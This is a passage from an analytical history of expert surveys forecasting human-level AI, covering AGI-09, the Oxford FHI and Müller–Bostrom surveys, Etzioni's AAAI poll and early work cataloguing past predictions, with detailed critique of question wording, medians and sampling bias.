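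### A questionnaire adapted from climate science

Baum and colleagues adapted their questions from several expert elicitations, particularly one that Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith published in 2006. Morgan's group had asked experts about aerosol forcing, the effect of fine airborne particles on the Earth's energy balance. Those experts could reason from measurements and models. The adapted questions could help respondents at AGI-09 state their beliefs precisely, but nobody there had comparable evidence about when human-level AI would arrive.

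The survey kept several safeguards of formal elicitation. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of each development, plus a "best estimate". That is two more estimates per person than Müller and Bostrom later collected. The 10% and 25% years also showed how early a respondent thought success might come, which the later rounds of RAND's study had not recorded.

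The organisers also wanted reasons, so they emailed follow-up questions after the survey. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 18 of the 21 respondents answered. The organisers published each person's range of dates for every development, alongside group medians. One of Morgan's reasons for keeping experts' judgements separate fits AI well. If experts have very different models of a subject, a combined distribution may not adequately represent what any of them thinks.

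The main drawback of using a written questionnaire at AGI-09 was the lack of an interviewer. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* generally recommends face-to-face interviews, because they leave more room for explanation and because experts may feel more responsible for an answer they give to a person than for one they write on an anonymous form. Questionnaires are cheaper and easier to standardise, and experts can fill them in when it suits them. At AGI-09, respondents could at least ask the organisers what a question meant, and some did. But with a form, nobody asks someone who has just written "2075" whether it might take until 2200, as Morgan would in an interview. The emailed questions came after respondents had settled on their numbers.

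The experts also came from a narrower group than in Morgan's work, because everyone in this study had come to a conference for researchers trying to build AGI. Someone who thought the goal was hopeless had little reason to attend.

### Four milestones instead of one

"Human-level AI" can mean many things, so the organisers asked separately about four milestones, which Goertzel and colleagues described as follows:

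- the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for a human
- the problem-solving ability of a third-grade pupil, a child of about eight or nine
- scientific research worthy of a Nobel prize
- superhuman intelligence

These were more specific than Michie's "intelligence at adult human level" but still left plenty of room for interpretation. Some respondents asked which version of the Turing test the organisers meant. The organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass with tricks. They gave this advice aloud, so people who didn't ask may have had the shorter test in mind.

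The difficulty of the test depends on the judges as much as the length. AI Impacts inferred from the paper that its authors, at least, were thinking of ordinary social conversation. One respondent had assumed a much harder test. In a blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), he wrote that he had always imagined judges who understood psychiatry, brain function and AI well enough to expose a weaker intelligence quickly. A machine might chat convincingly with a stranger for an hour many years before it could fool such a panel. Respondents may therefore have given different dates partly because they had different tests in mind.

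The third-grade milestone had a similar problem. One expert pointed out that better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third grader. AI Impacts describes the milestone as passing an online third-grade test, which is much easier than matching a child's general problem-solving ability.

### The dates for the Turing test

The median years by which respondents gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. Counting from 2009, the 50% year was 31 years away and the 90% year was 66, a ratio of about 2.1, compared with a typical ratio of 1.8 in RAND's study. Most respondents expected human-level AI within the coming decades. Even the most pessimistic gave at least a 10% chance that some of the milestones would arrive within a few decades.

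The 2040 figure depends on what respondents meant by a "best estimate". AI Impacts treats it as the 50% year and thinks almost everyone did the same, although Participant 17 seems to have meant something else. A respondent could also have given the most likely year. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, that year usually comes before the 50% year, so if many people answered this way, the median 50% year would be later than 2040. The other answers are only a loose check, because a best estimate earlier than the respondent's own 25% year cannot be a 50% year, but one between the 25% and 75% years could be either.

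### What the medians hide

It is tempting to read 2020, 2040 and 2075 as the forecast of a typical respondent. But each figure is the median of a separate list, and the person in the middle of one list may be near the end of another. Three invented respondents are enough to produce the same medians:

| Respondent | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
| B | 2020 | 2060 | 2200 |
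| C | 2030 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Median | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Anyone who planned around the medians in the bottom row would be using a forecast that all three reject. A is nearly certain that a machine will pass by 2030, while B gives a 10% chance that none will pass before 2200.

As with the 1972 poll, the medians don't determine the group's average probability. If all 21 people answered and each person's best estimate was the year by which they saw a 50% chance, the average chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 could be anywhere from 26% (11 people at 50% and ten at zero) to 74% (ten people at 100% and 11 at 50%). For AGI-09, however, readers can narrow these bounds with the individual ranges in the paper.

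The answers on superhuman intelligence seem to have been more divided. Another blogger, in a post also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), counted the best guesses in the magazine's chart. By his count, 11 of the 21 respondents expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine said "never". The median is the eleventh answer, so it falls in the 2040s or earlier. If two of those 11 respondents had said "never" instead, the median would have been "never".

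One reader counted these figures from a chart, and they don't fit perfectly with the respondent's own reading of other parts of it. But if they are even roughly right, a median date for superhuman AI would badly misrepresent the group, because almost half its members didn't expect superhuman AI at all.

### Why a Nobel prize might come first

Respondents broadly agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone. They disagreed about the order of the other three, which surprised Goertzel and colleagues. If machines developed as people do, social conversation would come long before Nobel-quality science.

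Several respondents argued that machines would do Nobel-level work before they passed the Turing test. One thought a machine that could pass the test would need the same kinds of intelligence as a Nobel-winning one, and would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. Another said it would have to hide its mental superiority. The respondent with the blog thought creative thinking was probably easier to build than a convincing imitation of a human mind, because people get bored, lose track of a task and care about sexual attraction, none of which helps with science. Goertzel and colleagues added that nobody has a compelling reason to pay for teaching a computer to seem less able than it is.

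This argument means that the 2040 date for passing the Turing test may be wrong as a date for human-level AI. It would be too late if a machine could do the work of a great scientist but fail the test because it didn't act human enough, and too early if a program could pass with fluent small talk. Respondents who disagreed about the order were relying on different ideas of what intelligence is, and Morgan advises against combining forecasts in that situation.

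Small differences between the milestones mean much less. Nine of the 21 people surveyed (42%) expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, and eight (38%) expected one to match a third-grader in that time, a difference of one person. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, the respondent noticed this gap and suggested that too many people remembered ELIZA, a 1960s program that fooled some users into thinking a doctor was writing to them.

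### An extra $100 billion a year

The organisers also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typing error, the questionnaire sometimes gave the figure as $1 billion. AI Impacts reports that the forecasts moved by only a few years with either figure.

The error makes it hard to say which sum produced this small effect. If many respondents had the lower figure in mind, their answers are weaker evidence of what a hundred times as much money would do. But the respondents' written reasons suggest that the correct figure wouldn't have changed many minds. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Some expected massive funding to slow the field down by turning scholars toward making money and administration, or to corrupt it and suppress dissent. One thought AGI would grow out of successive generations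 of tools, which would take time to mature whatever the budget.

Several respondents preferred giving modest grants to many groups over funding a single crash programme like the Manhattan Project. They pointed to earlier well-funded efforts that had followed one paradigm and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project.

The blogging respondent was more optimistic about what funding could achieve, but thought far less would be enough. He called $100 billion "a little rich", though he understood it as a way of asking what would happen if money were almost no obstacle. He thought a well-designed project with $2 to $4 billion over ten years would almost certainly build human-level AGI. Its managers would start several teams on $10 to $30 million each, then shift funds towards the most promising. Even the mistyped $1 billion a year would have more than covered his budget,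 so the error should have made little difference for him.

Goertzel and colleagues argued that the doubts about funding were very likely sincere, since these researchers would benefit most from the money. This is reasonable, but a researcher with an unusual approach might well lose out if all the money went to a rival's project, so opposition to a crash programme can also be self-interested. The argument also doesn't apply to the arrival dates, because early dates make AGI research look more worthwhile.

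### How to build it, and what could go wrong

The questionnaire listed seven specific technical approaches: evolutionary learning, neural networks, nonlinear dynamical systems, mathematical theory, probability theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, and a large hand-coded knowledge base. None had strong support from more than a few respondents, though probability theory did best. A strong majority favoured the eighth option, an integrative design that combines several approaches. A few respondents were very confident that robotics was the right path, while the rest thought AGI probably didn't need it.

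Respondents who favored integration didn't necessarily agree on what to integrate. One who wanted to combine neural networks with evolutionary learning and one who wanted to combine logic with a hand-coded knowledge base could both choose the integrative option, though they would build very different machines. The answers are good evidence that few respondents would have relied on a single technique, but not that they shared a plan that could support a shared date for human-level AI.

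The organisers asked for the probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if the first machine to pass the Turing test was built by an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit. Respondents answered separately for each builder, and their opinions differed widely. Four people gave a probability above 60% whoever built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, so most thought the builder made a difference, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Several worried mainly about AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

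The AGI-09 survey used numerical probabilities, so a 60% risk meant the same thing to everyone. This was an advance on the 1972 poll, which offered words such as "negligible" and "substantial". Morgan has shown that even experts can interpret such words very differently. When members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to words of this kind, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000.

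It was much less clear which outcomes counted as negative, so two people could expect the same future, with machines doing nearly all the work, and give opposite answers about the risk. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all trained intellectual work for pennies an hour, and that AGI would probably eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs. Goertzel and colleagues thought this would be disruptive but not necessarily bad. Another respondent imagined AGI bringing great wealth, great health and a long, early retirement for everyone.

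### How far the answers can be trusted

Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics in AI or related fields, including six PhD students. Six others led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, and two were researchers at major corporations. The last two were a senior administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

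Goertzel and colleagues argued that these people were the experts most involved in building advanced AI, and that their experience made their predictions worth considering carefully. They also told readers to take the answers with "multiple grains of salt" and said the results proved nothing about what the future holds.

AI Impacts accepted that the respondents were experts but thought they were probably highly selected for optimism about dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found evidence that supports this view: people at a 2018 event that included the AGI conference gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences. But early dates don't prove that a group is biased. A researcher may join the field because she already expects quick success, or she may expect it because her work has taught her something that outsiders have missed. Both explanations fit the AGI-09 results,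 and a survey of only AGI researchers can't show which is right.

The group's small size adds further uncertainty. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of all AGI researchers, which they weren't, a range with about a 97% chance of capturing that population's median would run from the sixth-earliest answer to the sixteenth. By the two bloggers' counts, nine respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, and 15 expected it by the 2040s. The sixth answer would then be about 2030 or earlier, and the sixteenth would come after the 2040s. A median of 2040 is thus uncertain by at least a decade either way, without correcting for who attended the conference.

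Goertzel and colleagues compared their findings with two earlier polls. The futurist entrepreneur Bruce Klein ran one of them online. The other took place in 2006 at the AI@50 conference, among a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. They were asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said "never".

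The authors concluded that the three studies broadly agreed, because in each, significant numbers of informed people thought AGI likely around the middle of the century or plausibly sooner. This is a generous reading of a poll in which 82% thought that simulating every aspect of human intelligence would happen after 2056 or never. Part of the gap may come from the question, since that goal is more demanding than passing a conversation test. Even so, the comparison suggests that the views of the researchers at AGI-09 were not representative of the wider field.

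The magazine article ended by claiming that it was no longer a fringe belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner." The survey shows this only for people who attended an AGI conference, where the belief was to be expected. The journal article concluded more cautiously that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. The views of twenty-one informed people are enough to justify that conclusion, because a possibility can deserve attention even when most experts doubt it.

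### What was new

AGI-09 is the earliest survey on AI Impacts' list to yield the years by which experts gave human-level AI, or something close to it, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. RAND's final rounds had asked for probabilities about an IQ-test machine rather than human-level AI in general, and AI@50 and Klein's poll had each asked for a single prediction. AGI-09 is also the earliest of the four surveys since 2006 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in academic outlets. By publishing in a peer-reviewed forecasting journal, Baum and colleagues gave later researchers a study to cite, criticise and repeat with other groups. Both Oxford surveys asked for the same three probabilities.

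## The two Oxford surveys, 2011–2013

In January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University polled attendees at its conference on machine intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent similar questions to about 550 people. In 2016, the head of an AI research institute ran his own poll and claimed that it refuted theirs.

### The conference poll of 2011

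The 2011 organisers collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, implying that roughly 85 people were eligible. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as one that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Meeting this definition is much harder than passing a Turing test. Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of human-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, and they could answer "never".

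| | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% year | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% year | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The median 50% year was ten years later than the AGI-09 figure for the Turing test, but the median 90% year was 75 years later. Counting from 2011, the 90% year was about 3.6 times as far away as the 50% year, compared with 2.1 times at AGI-09. Müller and Bostrom later noted a significant overlap between the two groups, so differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The harder definition probably explains some of it.

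Two of the 35 thought such a machine impossible, and three more gave it an eventual chance of between 50% and 90%, so none of these five had a year by which they thought it 90% likely. Sandberg and Bostrom described the table's figures as those of the "remaining responses", so they seem to have left the five out. If we count the five as later than any year, the median 90% year is the 18th of 35 answers rather than the midpoint of 30, and falls between 2150 and 2250.

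Respondents also divided a total probability of 100% among five possible long-run consequences, from extremely good to extremely bad. The two extremes received the most weight. Many individuals gave high probabilities to both, so the group had not split into optimists and pessimists.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked what milestone would show that human-level machines were at most five years away. Some people named a machine as intelligent as a rat or a mouse, while others named one as intelligent as an ape or a seven-year-old child, or an AI that could do AI research as well as a person. Someone who chooses the rat thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting that far, while someone who chooses the AI researcher thinks the work stays difficult almost until the end. They could both predict human-level AI by 2050 and still disagree about much of what should happen before then.

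The authors called the poll informal and told readers to take it with "a large grain of salt". The group was small and self-selected, and the questionnaire was simple. Some people had also come in visiting groups whose members presumably thought alike, so the 35 answers contained less information than 35 independent ones would have. In a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), Sandberg wrote that the study didn't prove anything in particular, and that people who answer this kind of survey seem to have a fairly similar mental model.

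AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* raises the same concern as with AGI-09, that the conference attracted people who expected AI unusually soon. It also treats the 41% response rate as limiting bias, which seems generous when about 50 people didn't answer.

Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else on the questions they compared, including one about IBM's Watson computer. But only eight respondents worked in AI and robotics and six in philosophy, so a statistical test would detect only a very large difference.

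### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

Müller, a philosopher who worked in Oxford and Thessaloniki, designed the next survey with Bostrom. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they explained that earlier organisers had questioned particular groups and small samples, sometimes with flawed methods. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take their survey.

| Group | Members | When asked | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
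|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI and its impacts | About ten days after the conferences, in December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | About 250 | 26 | 10% |
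| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Total | | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Most people received an email with a personal link to an online form, then up to two reminders at ten-day intervals. Müller and Bostrom couldn't get individual addresses for members of the Greek association, so they wrote to its mailing list. For the TOP100 group, they took the top 100 authors by total citations from Microsoft Academic Search, replaced those who had died with the next names in the ranking, and looked up email addresses on the web.

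Müller and Bostrom thought the response rates reflected how well each group knew them. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and the two men had organised one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. They assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them.

As a result, 115 of the 170 responses (68%) came from people who had attended the organisers' own conferences, and only 29 came from the most cited authors. The blog Slate Star Codex later complained that the survey had oversampled experts at "weird futurist conferences". The complaint is fair for the AGI group, which Müller and Bostrom themselves thought was biased towards early dates, but less so for the Thessaloniki group. Members of the latter were mostly theorists, often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy, and one of their keynote speakers was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher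 famous for attacking the field.

Several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one questionnaire and counted the answers once for every group. Someone who had been to both Thessaloniki and Oxford would appear in the PT-AI results, in the AGI results, and twice in the combined results. This is sensible for comparing groups, but it means the 170 responses came from fewer than 170 people. The effect on the combined medians is probably small if "several" means a handful.

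### The questions, and what changed after 2011

Müller and Bostrom asked only four questions about AI and three about the respondent, because they wanted a short form that more people would answer. They also wanted to compare the answers with those from earlier surveys, and they reworded and reused two questions from 2011.

| | 2011 | 2012–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | A machine that can do most human professions, performing each at least as well as a typical human |
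| Condition | No global catastrophe halts progress | Human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption |
| Dates | 10%, 50% and 90% years, or "never" | The same, with years from 2012 to 5000 on a menu and a box for "never" |
| Consequences | Probabilities for five outcomes of human-level "and beyond human-level" machines | Probabilities for the same five outcomes of HLMI, which had to add up to 100% |

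They dropped the questions about who would build the machine, which milestone would come shortly before it, and how closely it would resemble a brain. They added one about promising research approaches and one about how soon superintelligence would follow.

The new wording makes it hard to compare the dates. "Most human professions" sounds easier than "virtually all cognitive tasks", which should make the dates earlier. The new condition probably also makes them earlier, because it could rule out a long collapse in research funding, which might be a major disruption to science without being a global catastrophe. But many jobs involve physical work. One respondent, Argyris Dentsoras, assumed that HLMI would have to cover physical activities, which could push his dates later. The combined median 50% year was 2040, ten years earlier than in 2011, but we can't tell how much of the difference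 reflects a change of opinion.

Müller and Bostrom asked about research approaches first because they wanted people to think about what HLMI would require before estimating when it would arrive. In formal elicitation, an interviewer talks through the problem with each expert, but here respondents ticked approaches on a list. Cognitive science was the most popular choice at 48%, followed by artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). A third ticked methods that were still completely unknown. Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and no one in the TOP100 group. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

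### "Most human professions"

Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial intelligence", "AGI" and "singularity" in their definition because these terms would have linked the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They also avoided "human-level", which they thought provoked resistance. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it by what a machine can do. The precaution can't have achieved much, since they called the questionnaire "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence" and told invitees that the results were for Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

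One expert objected to the definition because he or she couldn't say what a typical human is, and answered only after some persuasion. The phrase "at least as well as a typical human" is also ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession, but it could also mean a typical person, which would be a very low standard for a job like surgery that most people can't do.

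They conceded that they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. Suppose an economy has 1,000 professions, and 100 of them employ 70% of all workers. A machine that could do only those 100 would do the work of most workers but only a tenth of the professions.

Respondents raised further problems in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of remarks that PT-AI's organisers published. One asked whether a system built for a single profession would count, or whether the machine had to learn any profession as a person does. If separate systems counted, this respondent thought the target might already have been reached. That also depended on whether "scientist" is one profession or hundreds.

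Mark Bishop thought machines might reach the standard in separate, tightly specified fields, but he couldn't imagine one that reached it in most fields at once. Given the question's wording, he therefore had to answer "never". Rolf Pfeifer, another respondent, expected the whole range of professions to have changed by the time anything like HLMI arrived. He found the questions fun to think about but extremely hard to answer with more than a guess.

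Bishop and the anonymous respondent might have agreed about every machine engineers would build in the next fifty years and still given dates centuries apart.

### The dates

| Median answer | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% year | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% year | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |

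The groups' forecasts were closer than their backgrounds would suggest. The theorists from Thessaloniki and the most cited authors differed by only two years in the median year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. The AGI group's median was eight to ten years earlier than those of the other groups.

People usually quote the combined figure of 2040, but three of the four groups gave a median of 2048 or later. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so it strongly influenced the combined result. The simple average of the four group medians is 2047. Müller and Bostrom summarised the survey with a range of 2040 to 2050, which describes the results better than 2040 alone.

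AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the TOP100 group. These are the medians for all groups combined, apparently copied into the wrong row. The error makes the most cited authors' median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI look ten years earlier than it was.

The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Two respondents ticked it for the 10% year, seven for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year. The omission hardly affects the 10% and 50% medians. If the other 142 respondents all gave a 90% year, Müller and Bostrom's median is the midpoint of those 142 answers. Counting the 28 as later than any year puts the median between the 85th and 86th answers, about 60% of the way through the 142. The median 90% year would therefore probably be later than 2075 with the "never" answers included, though the published medians don't show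 by how much.

The same omission could explain why the TOP100 group's median 90% year is only 20 years after its median 50% year, compared with 43 years in the Greek group. The most cited authors may have been unusually sure of themselves, or more of them may have ticked "never" for the 90% year and been left out of the calculation.

Other answers suggest that some people didn't take the form very seriously, or didn't understand it. About 30 respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the question on research approaches, yet only two ticked "never" for the 10% year. Unless nearly all of the 30 skipped the question on dates, most of them gave a year by which they saw a 10% chance of human-level AI after saying that no method would ever help to build it. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough, which an interviewer could have checked.

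### Superintelligence and its consequences

For the last two questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would eventually exist. They gave the probability that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI's arrival, and within thirty years. They then divided 100% among the five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The first two columns of figures below are medians and the last two are means.

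| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad impact | Extremely bad impact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| Combined | 10% | 75% | 31% | 18% |

The form described an extremely bad impact as an "existential catastrophe".

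The groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI than about when it would arrive. Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This is true of the AGI group, but the median answer among the most cited authors (the TOP100 group) was an even chance of superintelligence within that time. Their other main finding, a chance of about one in three that the development would be bad or extremely bad, also comes mostly from the two conference groups. In the Greek and TOP100 groups the figure was about one in five, which is still alarming and is the better figure for a reader who distrusts the conference samples.

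Müller and Bostrom reported the answers about impact under the heading of superintelligence, but the question was about HLMI. The 2011 form had explicitly included machines beyond the human level. A respondent in 2013 could have answered "on balance bad" while thinking mainly about jobs and not about superintelligence. One respondent wrote that the biggest social problem would probably be distributing the wealth that machines produced after replacing human labour.

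Tom Ziemke objected in the published comments to having to assume that HLMI would exist. He didn't believe it would, and he doubted that anyone could interpret answers from people who had to assume something they thought would never happen. A survey can legitimately ask people what would follow from an event they consider unlikely. But someone who considers HLMI impossible has no particular version of it in mind, so their answer doesn't tell us much.

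### The people who didn't answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who considered HLMI unlikely or the concept confused would ignore the survey. Their letter to the most cited authors asked for a reply "even (or especially)" from those who considered the exercise futile or misguided. Dreyfus still refused, telling them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that anyone who discussed imminent superintelligence didn't understand why AI had failed.

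To find out what the majority who hadn't responded thought, they picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100 group, and sent them personal emails pressing them to answer. They left out the AGI group because its bias seemed to be in the opposite direction, and the Greek group because they didn't know which of its members had answered.

Three of the 28 replied. The two from the TOP100 group gave very early dates. Together, their 50% year was 25 years before the group's median, or about 2025. The one from the PT-AI group gave a 50% year later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. (The paper's figures for these two gaps conflict, so the exact year is unclear.)

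Müller and Bostrom concluded that the sample was too small for confident judgement but did not support the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. This conclusion relies too much on the comparison with the mean. A few extremely late dates had pulled the PT-AI group's mean 50% year to 2092, so almost any forecast would look early beside it. The person from Thessaloniki gave a later date than the median, as Müller and Bostrom had feared non-respondents would. After two reminders and a personal appeal, 25 of the 28 people still hadn't answered, and they probably include those most hostile to the survey.

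The check was a good idea, though. If most of the 28 had replied, their answers would have shown fairly directly whether people who didn't respond to the survey were more sceptical than those who did. With only three replies, that question is as open as it was before.

Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions. They hoped someone would later repeat the exact questionnaire to see how opinions had changed. They published a short version of the paper in 2014 and the full version as a book chapter in 2016. Müller posted *Future progress in artificial intelligence* online again in August 2025, so a reader who sees only that date could mistake 2040 for a recent forecast, although the answers date from 2012 and 2013.

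### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* that criticised press coverage of the long-term risks of AI. He blamed Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had cited the survey, and complained that opinion surveys were Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive. The article also presented Etzioni's own survey.

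According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni ran his survey through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which sent an anonymous form in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The form's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

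| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5% of the fellows had chosen a later date or "never", he concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Etzioni that November. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, Russell had said that progress was rapid, that AI would be harder to control than engineered organisms, and that it was time for the field to "grow up". In Etzioni's survey, he had ticked "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, that answer was evidence that researchers weren't worried about AI, even though Russell was one of the best-known researchers who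 were.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat, but Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also argued that if a distant date made a risk unimportant, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom hadn't claimed that superintelligence was close, and he thought the medians in his own survey put too little probability on late dates.

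They also argued that the two sets of results were entirely consistent. A researcher whose answers matched the TOP100 medians would see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and, once it exists, a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years. If Etzioni asked her in March 2016 when superintelligence would arrive, she would tick "more than 25 years", because she would think that HLMI itself would probably not have arrived by 2041. Müller and Bostrom would report that she considers superintelligence a serious prospect this century, while Etzioni would report the same beliefs as placing it beyond the foreseeable horizon.

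Müller and Bostrom's survey differs from Etzioni's mainly in the event it covered. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would match typical people in most professions, while Etzioni asked when one would far exceed the best people in nearly every field. Müller and Bostrom did ask about superintelligence, but only for the chance that it would follow HLMI within a certain time.

Etzioni's broad answer bands also hide important differences. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and one who saw a 1% chance would both have had good reason to tick "more than 25 years", yet that difference is what matters to someone deciding whether to prepare. The same band also covers both 2045 and 2500.

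Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, but they overstated their case in places. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could equally well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. Those experts had only chosen a date rather than "never", which a person can do while thinking success merely likely. Dafoe and Russell also called Etzioni's survey instrument inferior to Bostrom's. That is a fair criticism of the question he asked, but he had the better sample of senior researchers, with 80 replies from 193 people compared with Bostrom's 29 from 100. When Dafoe and Russell appealed to the most cited researchers, they didn't mention that 71 of the 100 hadn't answered.

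A quarter of the fellows in Etzioni's survey said that superintelligence would never arrive. Müller and Bostrom hadn't asked that question, so their data can neither confirm nor contradict the result. In their 2012–2013 survey, only 4% of the responses had "never" for the 50% year, but the question was about HLMI, a much easier target than superintelligence. "Entirely consistent" is therefore a little too strong. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, more modestly described the two sets of results as similar.

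Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He said he still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many details, but he didn't return to the question of whether a danger more than 25 years away is too distant to matter.

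## Collecting and testing past predictions, 2012–2015

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom wrote that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to put success about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. They relied on a project that treated decades of published predictions as data. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported its first results in *How We're Predicting AI*. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which paid to collect the predictions.

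### From quotations to dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for something like human-level AI. Sotala categorised the predictions, partly by method. Some predictors had extrapolated a trend, some had argued from philosophy, and some had relied on their own or someone else's authority. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to one year, his estimate of the predictor's median date.

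If a predictor gave a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, Armstrong used that year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" became 2032. For a survey, he used the median expert's answer. Some people had predicted only when partial AI or superintelligent AI would arrive. He did not adjust those dates because the list had few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

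Phrases like "within thirty years" were harder to date. Someone who wrote that in 2000 may have meant a range, with a midpoint of 2015, or a deadline of 2030. Armstrong read extracts from the original texts and used his judgement. He released the collection in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged others to work out their own dates, using rules they had fixed in advance. The collection included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer stood by.

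### Which tasks suit expert judgement

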